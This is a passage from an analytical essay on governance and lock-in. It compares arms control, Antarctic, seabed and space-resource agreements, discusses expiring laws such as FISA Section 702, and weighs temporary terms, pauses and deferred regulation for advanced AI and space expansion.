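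The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first, then work out how to check compliance.

This was a commitment problem. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have had to give up its bombs before it could find out whether anyone else was making them. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when a UN commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin was already in a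 hurry to get one, so better terms probably would not have saved the plan.

### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was landing supplies. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them.

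Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Article IV freezes territorial claims. Countries don't give up their existing claims or have to recognise anyone else's, but they can't make new claims or enlarge old ones. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim, so building fifty research stations would give it no better legal title than before. This removed much of the reason to race for territory.

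Countries gave up little by joining the Antarctic Treaty. Nobody knew of anything in Antarctica worth the expense of extracting, and both superpowers mainly wanted to keep the other from putting weapons there. Compliance is also easy to check, because any country with a vote under the treaty can send observers to any station at any time, or fly over it. Britain and Argentina, which both claim territory in Antarctica, stayed in the treaty even when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the fighting didn't spread to the area the treaty covers.

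The treaty's members first tried to regulate mining. In 1988 they finished a convention that would have allowed some mining, but Australia and France refused to sign it. In 1991 the members instead banned all mining except for scientific research. The ban has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. Until then, all the voting members have to agree to change it. From 2048, any of them can call a review conference, which could adopt a change by a majority that included three quarters of the countries that had a vote in 1991. For the change to take effect, three quarters of the current voting members would have to ratify it, including every country that had a vote in 1991, so each of those countries has a veto. Binding rules for mining would also have to be in force before the ban could end. If the conference adopted a change that hadn't taken effect after three years, a country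 could give notice and leave the mining ban two years later.

No one has yet made a valuable discovery that would test the ban. The exception for science also leaves some room for doubt, since a seismic survey of the seabed looks the same whether a geologist or an oil company wants the results. Russian ships have carried out such surveys for years. But an oil rig would be very hard to mistake for research, so other countries would probably have years of warning.

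### A shield that could make a first strike safe

A missile shield works much better for a country that strikes first. Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear warheads, and its rival has 100 interceptors that each have an 80% chance of stopping one. If the country fires all its warheads, about 920 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 95% of the warheads on the ground, it can fire two interceptors at each of the 50 that are left, and on average only two warheads get through.

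The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 not to defend their whole territories. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, which they reduced to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptors per site. It also banned developing interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. Neither country gave up much, because the interceptors of the time worked poorly and an attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads, which cost less than adding interceptors. The United States shut its only site in 1976, within months of completing it.

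Each side used its own satellites to check on the other, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the treaty allowed radars of that kind. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The checking worked, and the six-year wait for an admission was tolerable because one radar fell far short of a national missile defense.

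The United States ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without breaking its terms. Either side could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. President Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing missile threats from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia was too weak to stop it but still had thousands of warheads. The next day, Russia abandoned an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

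Two decades after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States had 44 interceptors guarding its territory against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack, so the withdrawal looks less dangerous than critics feared. But the treaty banned orbiting interceptors like those planned for Golden Dome, and no treaty now prohibits them.

### The ocean floor

Parts of the deep seabed are covered in potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted this principle. No country can claim that part of the seabed, and anyone who wants to mine it needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica.

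The convention includes a rule to stop the richest countries from taking the best sites. A company from a rich country that applies for a site must propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority then picks one half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. This works only if the Authority can judge the value of each half, so the applicant must also hand over its survey data.

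Many poorer countries hoped for a share of the wealth from seabed mining, and maritime powers wanted the convention's guarantees of free passage for ships. The United States objected to the mining rules and refused to sign. A 1994 agreement weakened the rules to meet many of its objections, but the United States still hasn't joined the convention. Secret mining would be difficult because a ship has to stay above the site for long periods with its equipment on the seabed.

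Seabed mining was unprofitable for decades, so the rule had little to prevent. Demand for battery metals and worries about China's control of their supply then made the lumps more attractive. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 US law, including in areas outside national waters. Within days, a US subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied for a permit. In January 2026 the responsible US agency finalised a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time.

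The 1980 law states that the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed. In the American view, a company can own the metal it brings up even though nobody owns the ocean floor, just as a fishing boat can own its catch. Most other countries reject this view because they agreed in the convention that nobody may take the minerals without the Authority's permission.

The United States went around the system for seabed metal, which is discouraging because the metal is a modest prize that wouldn't let anyone dominate the world. But the United States never accepted the system, so this is weaker evidence about rules that a country has agreed to follow.

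### Why space could have a single winner

Space holds far more resources than Earth. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that a country with a temporary lead could use that lead to claim most of this energy, and would then control more than 99.9% of all resources without attacking anyone.

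It is unclear whether the leading country could take a larger share of new resources than its share of world output. If the United States produced 60% of the world's output, it might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw the danger. But Davidson points out that even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology briefly gives the United States 90% of world output. If everyone stays on Earth, other countries can eventually copy the technology and catch up. But if the United States has meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system, the others will have only a tenth of the energy even after they copy the technology.

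A country could collect the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build one by taking apart Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels powers the first mines, the mines supply material for more collectors, and those power more mines. The process takes about 31 years, and most of the material comes in the last four.

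This pattern rewards whoever starts first. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a rival who started four years late would need to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, for example $40 billion if the leader had begun with $500 million. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. The post attributes roughly 30% of the long-term future to competition within the solar system, 70% to competition on Earth, and almost nothing to the race for other stars.

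These numbers are one person's guesses, and commenters on the post raise good objections. One says that any country able to build a swarm could also expand its industry on Earth very quickly, so its rivals would be racing too and wouldn't wait for years. Another compares the gap between today's space research and a self-building asteroid mine to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. Closing the first gap quickly would take a project larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. This objection is strong against a secret swarm built with today's methods, but weaker against one built after an intelligence explosion, when AI might do most of the research and robots most of the work.

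According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), SpaceX already launches nearly 80% of all the payload sent into space. Forethought's November podcast episode discusses whether the United States could use its lead in launches to lock rivals out. It also covers advantages the first mover would have, such as access to scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from mistakes.

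Filling Earth's orbit with debris probably would not prevent others from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers a chain reaction in which fragments of broken satellites destroy more satellites. This could be disastrous for anything that stays in orbit, but rockets pass through so quickly that the cost of a launch would hardly rise. A country that wanted to stop its rivals' launches would have to shoot at their rockets or launch sites, which would be an obvious act of war.

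### Six hours of sunlight

Reaching other galaxies might take surprisingly little of a Dyson swarm's energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the energy needed to send self-copying craft to every galaxy that they could ever reach. In the most expensive of their main cases, the craft travel at 80% of the speed of light and use nuclear fusion to slow down at the other end. About 760 million galaxies are within range, and each gets two craft in case one hits a speck of dust. Each craft has a mass of 15 tons, nearly all of it fuel for braking. The total energy is

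1.5 billion craft × 9 × 10²⁰ joules ≈ 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules

The Sun emits this much energy in about an hour. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns only a third of the sunlight into useful power, and that the launchers waste half of that. The launch therefore takes six times as long, which gives the six hours in the title. Launching slower craft that brake with nuclear fission takes only half an hour, but they reach fewer galaxies.

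The estimate depends most on how small a self-copying machine can be. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams, including the AI and the arms it would use to start building. They reason that an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into an oak. But no engineer has designed such a machine. The most detailed existing design, from 1980, is for a 500-ton machine, about 17 million times as heavy. With that payload, the estimate rises from six hours to about 11,400 years.

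They also assume that people can eventually build anything that exists in nature, and that machines can do any task that people can. They expect the necessary AI and self-copying machines within a few thousand years, although an intelligence explosion might bring them much sooner. They wanted to show why it is so puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens, not to predict what humanity would do. The calculation shows that energy probably wouldn't be the obstacle for a civilisation that already had a Dyson swarm, but it leaves out rivals, who might object to one country using the Sun's entire output for six hours.

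### Would first claims last?

Arriving first matters much more if nobody can take a star system by force later. On Earth, defense-dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, has always been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to beat them. But Forethought's essay on path-dependence suggests that star systems could stay defense-dominant indefinitely, because at some point there may be no weapons left to invent.

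Distance is the main reason to think defenders would have the advantage. An attacker 100 light years away sees the target as it was a century ago, and its weapons take at least another century to arrive. It has to plan for 200 years of defence-building that it can't see, then wait 100 more to find out whether the attack worked. The defender can use all of its star's energy locally and can rebuild after a strike. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that a defender would need only a fifth of its energy to withstand everything an equally large system could send. It also suggests that new arrivals would be vulnerable for about twenty years, until they had built a Dyson swarm.

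Even on these numbers, where one system can hold off five, a power with fifty could overwhelm a neighbour with only one. Defense-dominance also protects whatever distribution exists. It would help a hundred countries with a few thousand stars each to stay independent, but it would also protect the monopoly of a single country that got everything. So the way people first divide up the stars could matter more than anything they do later. An auction might be no better than a race, since the richest bidder at the time could buy a permanent advantage.

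### Who owns what a miner digs up?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bars countries from claiming part of this prize. Under Article II, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. During the negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to land people on the Moon, and neither could be sure of winning. The ban on claims protected each from the risk that the other would land first and claim territory, and there was no industry in space to object.

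The Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit each other's bases on the Moon if access is mutual, but it does not provide for inspections of objects in orbit. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

The largest gap in the Outer Space Treaty concerns resources. The treaty clearly stops a country from claiming an asteroid, but it doesn't settle whether a company can mine one and sell the material. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own, use and sell any space resources they obtain, while denying that this amounts to a claim of sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The reasoning is the same as for fishing on the high seas,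 where a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. It is fairly convincing for a few tons of ice from the Moon, but much less so when a miner uses up a whole asteroid and leaves nothing for anyone else.

The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven other countries adopted in 2020, support the American reading. More than sixty countries have now signed, but not China or Russia. The accords also provide for temporary safety zones, in which countries coordinate to avoid interfering with each other's work. These zones are sensible where landings throw up dust. But the most useful places on the Moon, such as sunny ridges next to craters that may hold ice, are small, so a zone around one could keep others out for as long as the work continued.

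The 1979 Moon Agreement is a stricter alternative. It made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, as on the seabed, but fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and none is a leading space power. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* concludes that taking over the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm is currently legal. American law lets companies mine asteroids, and nobody has objected to spacecraft collecting sunlight. A court might decide that using nearly all the Sun's light is a form of appropriation, but no court has considered the question, and it is hard to see how one would enforce such a ruling.

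Governments are negotiating principles on space resources, but the principles would not be binding. A UN working group published its first draft in 2025. The Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that countries disagreed about the definition of space resources, how to share the benefits, and who should license private companies. They also disagreed about basic wording. The July 2025 version of *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) has brackets around the word "exclusively" in a line about using space for exclusively peaceful purposes.

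Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, describes a new draft of the text from September 2026, in which the group's chair selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives. The group plans six meetings between that month and the next formal session in April 2027. Ünüvar thinks the principles may become the foundations of international law on space resources, but at least one country doesn't want them to become a treaty. Its delegation argued in 2026 that "we do not need further legally binding agreements," according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

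### Rules that start when the space economy is large

MacAskill would like countries to settle much larger questions while they still seem remote. In Forethought's essay on making the future better, he suggests rules for how many objects a country puts into orbit, how it uses resources elsewhere in the solar system, and how it uses anything beyond the solar system.

Such rules could take effect only once an intelligence explosion is under way, for example, or once economic activity in space reaches 1% of Earth's. A company that hopes to mine the Moon in the 2030s would then have little reason to oppose them. Countries would also be agreeing to them before they knew who would benefit.

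How soon the world would reach the 1% limit depends on what counts toward it. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so the limit would be about $1.2 trillion. Common estimates put today's space economy at around $600 billion, half the limit, but most of that comes from satellite services and equipment on the ground, such as navigation devices. If only materials and energy from beyond Earth's orbit counted, the total would be close to zero.

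The rule would also need to start early enough. If Earth's economy stayed the same size and the space economy doubled every year, the space economy would grow from 1% of Earth's to the same size in less than seven years. With monthly doubling, it would take less than seven months. Countries would have no time to negotiate once the limit was reached, so they would have to agree beforehand on what would happen next.

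The easiest of MacAskill's proposals to adopt is a clause that any new space law or treaty could include. It would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or for claims to anything there, unless others had verified that the trip was purely scientific. He thinks the clause could be added without much resistance because almost nobody plans to go. The exception for science might be hard to police. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that a self-copying machine could weigh 30 grams, one would fit easily inside a scientific probe. Inspectors would have to examine each craft before launch, since nobody could catch it afterwards.

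Restrictions alone don't settle who eventually gets what. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that seriously delaying expansion into space may require more agreement than countries can reach, given the commercial and military pressure to expand. It argues that deciding in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes is more promising. MacAskill says he doesn't know what the right allocation is. An equal share for everyone alive today, for instance, would leave out future generations, and some people might not want a distant star. He expects that without any agreement, whoever seizes resources will keep them.

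Members of a powerful alliance might prefer to skip the negotiations and take everything together, but Davidson discusses one reason for them to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal players can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. A player who foresees this may prefer a rule that protects everyone. Davidson doubts that this reasoning would deter a single country, whose government can prevent half its own economy from splitting off, or an alliance that shares a strong ideology.

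### Why some of these bans lasted

The agreements differ in how valuable the prize was, how easily others could see cheating, and whether anyone was close to winning.

| Agreement | Value of the prize at the time | Could others see cheating? | Was anyone close to winning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | Only with intrusive inspections | Yes, the United States | Never adopted |
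| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Low | Yes | No | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Mostly prestige | Partly | Not to owning territory | In force, but disputed on resources |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | High, but nobody could build a good shield | Yes | No | United States left in 2002 |
| Seabed rules, 1982 | Low until recently | Yes | No | In force, but the United States is going around them |
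| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | Low | Mostly | No | In force |

Six cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. Governments rarely sign a ban on something they badly want, so a treaty may last only because nobody was tempted to break it. The missile defence and seabed cases are the most informative because the restricted activity became more attractive after the agreement. The United States stopped accepting the limits even though cheating was no easier to hide than before.

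The United States left the missile treaty openly, with the required notice, and had never joined the seabed convention, so it didn't need to cheat on either. Inspections and satellites can protect a country against secret violations, but not against a rival that announces it is leaving. The notice period then becomes the main protection. Six months was plenty of time in 2001, when a missile shield took decades to build. The Outer Space Treaty requires one year's notice, but if the leading country's industry in space doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger by the end of that year.

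The terms of the agreements probably mattered too. The countries with territorial claims in Antarctica kept them, and both superpowers kept their nuclear deterrents under the missile treaty. No country had to make a dangerous sacrifice first and trust the others to follow. Under the Baruch Plan, one side would have had to do so, whether the countries followed the American or the Soviet sequence of steps.

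Advanced AI looks more like the atomic bomb in 1946 than Antarctica in 1959. Governments already regard it as enormously valuable, much of the work is invisible from outside, and a few companies and countries may think they are close to winning. A ban on claiming other stars would be much easier to agree on, because nobody can reach them yet and no industry depends on them. The asteroids and the Sun's energy fall in between. Nobody is mining asteroids yet, but investors have put tens of millions of dollars into companies that plan to start with them, and those companies will have more to lose from a rule each year.

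## Can temporary agreements and short pauses keep decisions open?

Countries that can't agree on a permanent rule for AI or space might still accept one that ends after a few years. In Forethought's essay on making the future better, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should have reauthorization clauses, which end them on a set date unless people renew them. He thinks this makes most sense where nobody is yet wise enough to decide well. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and the control of any national or international project to build AGI.

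### Jefferson's nineteen years

The idea is much older than AI. In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it during their lives but have no rights over it after they die.

Jefferson based his time limit on mortality statistics, as History News Network explains. He calculated that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead within about 19 years. The survivors would then no longer be a majority, so he concluded that every law and constitution should expire.

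Jefferson knew that people could repeal a bad law, but he thought letting it expire was better. Suppose that repealing or renewing a law requires the approval of two legislative chambers and a president, each equally likely to support or oppose the law. Opponents then have a one-in-eight chance of repealing it, and supporters have the same chance of renewing it if it expires. Whichever side has to act is at a big disadvantage, even though opinions are the same in both cases.

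Madison replied that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens. Wurman's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises Madison's argument that improvements such as the Constitution create a debt for the people who enjoy them. Madison also worried that, as the expiry date approached, nobody would know which property rights would survive, and factions would fight over what came next. A country that missed the deadline might have no government. He preferred to assume that people accepted a law if they could change it but left it alone.

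Silence is evidence of consent only if people are able to object. An AI that enforced a constitution forever would take that ability away, so Jefferson's argument is stronger against AI-enforced laws than it was against the laws of 1789. Such an AI could also enforce an expiry date as strictly as the rest of the text, if its makers included one. But Madison's worry about a gap is still serious, especially for a world government. It would be safer to let special powers expire while courts, property rights and basic services continue.

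### Counting computation instead of years

MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation, which he calls "subjective" time, as well as after a set number of years. If AI systems did decades of thinking and invention in one calendar year, a 20-year law might long outlast the circumstances its drafters had in mind.

Suppose a law lasts until the world has done as much computation as it would do in 20 years at today's rate. The law would expire after about four years if the rate doubled every year, and after about seven months if the rate doubled every month.

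People wouldn't necessarily deliberate any faster, though, so a legislature might have seven months to replace a law it had expected to keep for two decades. A company that disliked the law could run pointless calculations to end it sooner, and somebody would have to measure the world's computation reliably. A computation limit seems more useful for triggering an early review than for ending a law.

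### Intelsat's temporary terms

MacAskill's example of a temporary agreement that worked is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes its history. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it wanted a quick victory in its Cold War competition with the Soviet Union, and influence in developing countries that a purely American system might not have won. It also needed other countries to build or host ground stations.

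In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements. Each member's votes depended on how much it expected to use the network. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1% initially, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion, so a minimum of 50.5% implies an opening share closer to 61% (0.83 × 61 ≈ 50.6).

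The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone if the members failed to agree. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, required its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so it needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

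An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Abbott Washburn, who later negotiated for the United States, recalled that early Intelsat was "very much a creature of the United States". The definitive agreements changed this considerably:

| | Interim terms (1964) | Definitive terms (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 60%, and never less than half | At most 40%, however much it used the network |
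| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |
| Assembly with one vote per country | No | Yes |

The interim terms did not expire automatically, but continued until permanent ones took effect. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) required Intelsat's governing committee to submit a report recommending permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of that report. Members aimed to have the new terms in force by January 1970.

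Talks began in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise the following year, and the members agreed on a text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, three years late, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime. The members had agreed only to renegotiate the terms, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing that the terms would end.

MacAskill says the temporary terms helped bring other countries in, and the history mostly supports him. The promise of a later negotiation was largely a concession to Europe. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms in 1964 and bargain for better ones later. But they also joined because they wanted access to the technology, and because they had considered threatening to build a rival system before realising that they couldn't. They might well have joined a permanent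 organisation too, though probably after longer negotiations.

With AI, the leader's advantage might grow instead of shrinking. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Temporary terms would also be much less attractive to other countries. China, for example, might be alarmed today by the clause that reassured France in 1964, because a country that expects to be weaker in five years should want its guarantees now.

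MacAskill has since based a more detailed proposal on Intelsat. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends that the project avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and that it have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice. Members would need to renegotiate the project's terms before the project became too powerful for any of them to challenge.

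### A pause that people can extend

A country that can't agree on anything with its rivals could start by pausing its own frontier AI development for a month. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how such a pause, made by the leading country as an intelligence explosion begins, might lead to a much longer period of reflection. By the end of the month, the country's decision-makers may realise they need more time and extend the pause by another month, then by several. They would choose the length with far better information than anyone has today, and with advice from more capable AI.

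MacAskill suggests a similar approach to writing a constitution. Once aligned, human-level AI exists, the leading country would invite representatives of every country to a convention. They would have one month to agree on questions such as who gets the resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If a month isn't enough, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again.

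These plans depend on several assumptions:

- The leading country recognises an intelligence explosion early enough for a pause to be useful.
- It can stop for a month without losing its lead.
- It really does stop, including in secret military projects.
- A month of reflection makes people want more time.
- Those with the power to extend the pause use it to reflect, not to secure their own position.
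- Countries attend the convention, and the leading country obeys what they write.

MacAskill thinks the leading country could plausibly pause for a month and stay ahead. That depends on how far ahead it starts. It could begin the pause alone, but it couldn't continue for years unless its rivals stopped too, so a longer pause has to become an international agreement before the lead runs out.

A pause is less likely to last if it needs many extensions. Extending a one-month pause to 32 months, one month at a time, would take 31 extensions. If each had a 95% chance of being agreed, the pause would have only about a 20% chance of lasting that long. If each extension instead doubled the total length, only five would be needed, and the chance would rise to about 77% at the same 95% per extension. Longer extensions make the pause more likely to last, but they also give whoever controls it more time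 before anyone can object.

MacAskill discusses this danger, lock-in escape velocity, in the same essay. A short pause can grow into a long reflection by the same process that can turn a short dictatorship into a long one. If a government stopped private companies from developing AI but exempted its own military, every extension of the pause would prolong its monopoly. Requiring other countries or opposition parties to approve each extension would help, but it would make extensions harder to get.

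One month is also a very short time to write a constitution. The American convention of 1787 took about four months, and its delegates shared a language and had fought on the same side in a war. Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on rules for satellites. MacAskill admits the proposal is radical, but thinks it is less unrealistic than centuries of deliberation. AI advisers could draft and translate quickly, and delegates may compromise more readily on a text that lasts only a year. They would still need to decide what happens if the year ends without an agreement.

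### What happens when a law expires

The U.S. Congress has repeatedly renewed one surveillance law when such a deadline arrived. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target, including messages those targets exchange with Americans. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, renewed it almost unchanged in 2012, and renewed it with amendments in 2018 and 2024.

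Supporters and critics disagree about whether the 2024 renewal was a proper review. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than 50 reforms in it. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the renewal also let the government compel help from a much wider range of companies. Both can be right, because a deadline forces legislators to return to a law but leaves them free to expand a power as well as limit it.

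The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 law may have helped by making the FBI's internal approval procedures compulsory. But the FBI had already written those procedures, so the deadline can't explain the whole drop. Goitein warns that the FBI doesn't track every search and the true number may be much higher.

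Another deadline had a clearer effect in 2015, when the part of the Patriot Act that the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk was about to expire. Edward Snowden had revealed the collection two years earlier. Congress let the provision lapse briefly, then renewed it with a ban on bulk collection. The expiry date gave reformers leverage, but the public scandal and a recent court ruling also helped them. Congress let the same provision lapse again in March 2020 and had still not restored it five years later, so renewal isn't always routine.

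Section 702 itself expired for the first time on 12 June 2026, after the House failed to pass a short extension. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats opposed an extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The immediate cause of the lapse thus had little to do with a review of the law. A deadline gives legislators leverage, and they may use it in a different dispute.

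The surveillance continued after the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they run out. A court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, three months before the lapse, so the agencies can continue collecting until March 2027. A month after the lapse, Congress seemed in no hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

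Two senior Republican senators had also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. Such an order might not survive a court challenge. But their request shows that when a legislature lets a law lapse, the executive may try to decide what replaces it.

Supporters of surveillance want to renew Section 702 before a new Congress takes office, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. One option is to put the renewal into the annual defence bill, which legislators are very reluctant to reject. Congress used an earlier defence bill to extend Section 702 for four months in December 2023. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter against using the defence bill this way from 27 organisations, which expect the next Congress to be more open to reforms such as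 a warrant requirement. By early December 2026, Congress had not decided the matter.

Surveillance is an unusual subject because much of the evidence is secret and intelligence chiefs can warn that people will die if the powers lapse. It is still a useful comparison, since supporters of a powerful AI project could also cite secret evidence and warn of deaths. The surveillance example suggests that expiry dates create real opportunities for reform, but that the outcome depends on who controls the timetable and what continues after the deadline.

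Laws that grant a power should expire unless people renew them, while laws that restrict one should stay in force during a review, as the ban on mining in Antarctica does. When a law letting a president run a national AI project expires, the president at least loses the legal authority to run it. But if a ban on claiming asteroids is set to expire, the country best able to claim them only has to wait for the ban to end.

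Even if a power expires, the protection is weak when its holder keeps what it built. An AI project that lost its legal authority would still have its chips and trained models. A good reauthorization clause would have to specify who takes them over, and that party would need the means to take control.

### Preparing to regulate later

Governments could also keep options open by waiting to write most of the rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up governments' ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

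- AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- Its military uses will eventually require some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to provide that oversight.

Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals are about information and people. Companies would report risks to the government and publish the less sensitive information, and independent audits would come later. The law would protect employees who warned officials about serious dangers. Governments would test models, help companies protect them from theft, and pay enough to hire experts. These measures need not burden companies much. For example, one abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock think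 governments should spend almost without limit on such preparations, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost.

They oppose detailed rules now because early guesses go out of date and laws are hard to change. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the cost threshold faster than the legislature.

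Deregulation can close options too. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023), so it probably would not have lifted the ban or replaced the state laws with national ones.

That argument also counts against their own strategy. If Congress is too slow to replace state laws, it may also be too slow to write the stronger rules that Winter and Bullock want to leave until later. They warn that if governments wait for unmistakable risks before building institutional capacity, it will probably be too late for a measured response, but waiting to write the rules could have the same result.

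Waiting is useful only if a government can still act later, and it might lose that ability in several ways. A company could publish a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can recall. The army could come to depend on a single supplier, or one company could become too powerful to regulate.

Winter and Bullock would answer that a hasty rule can also do harm, and that a prepared government is less likely to overreact. In June 2026, two months after their essay appeared, the Commerce Department issued an order to Anthropic that used a foreign trade law to control a domestic company. This looks like the kind of improvisation they want to prevent.

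But a more capable government is also more capable of abusing its power. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals and suggest requiring governments to use only AI that follows the law. That is a substantive rule, and it would be much easier to pass before a government had many AI systems that didn't follow the law.

They also support "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a trigger is met, as MacAskill's proposed rules for space do. Such rules seem the best option for winner-take-all decisions. A legislature could agree now that no one person may command a large force of autonomous weapons, with the rule taking effect when the armed forces buy their first thousand. Almost nobody would have to change what they do today. The legislature would have to choose the trigger well, because a president who wanted to avoid the rule could stop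 at 999 and make each weapon ten times as powerful.

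## What happens when reversibility, shared control and enforcement conflict?

Even a well-timed rule can't always keep a decision both reversible and shared, because a step that secures one can give up the other. The table gives an example of each combination:

| | Somebody can withdraw or stop it | Nobody can withdraw or stop it |
|---|---|---|
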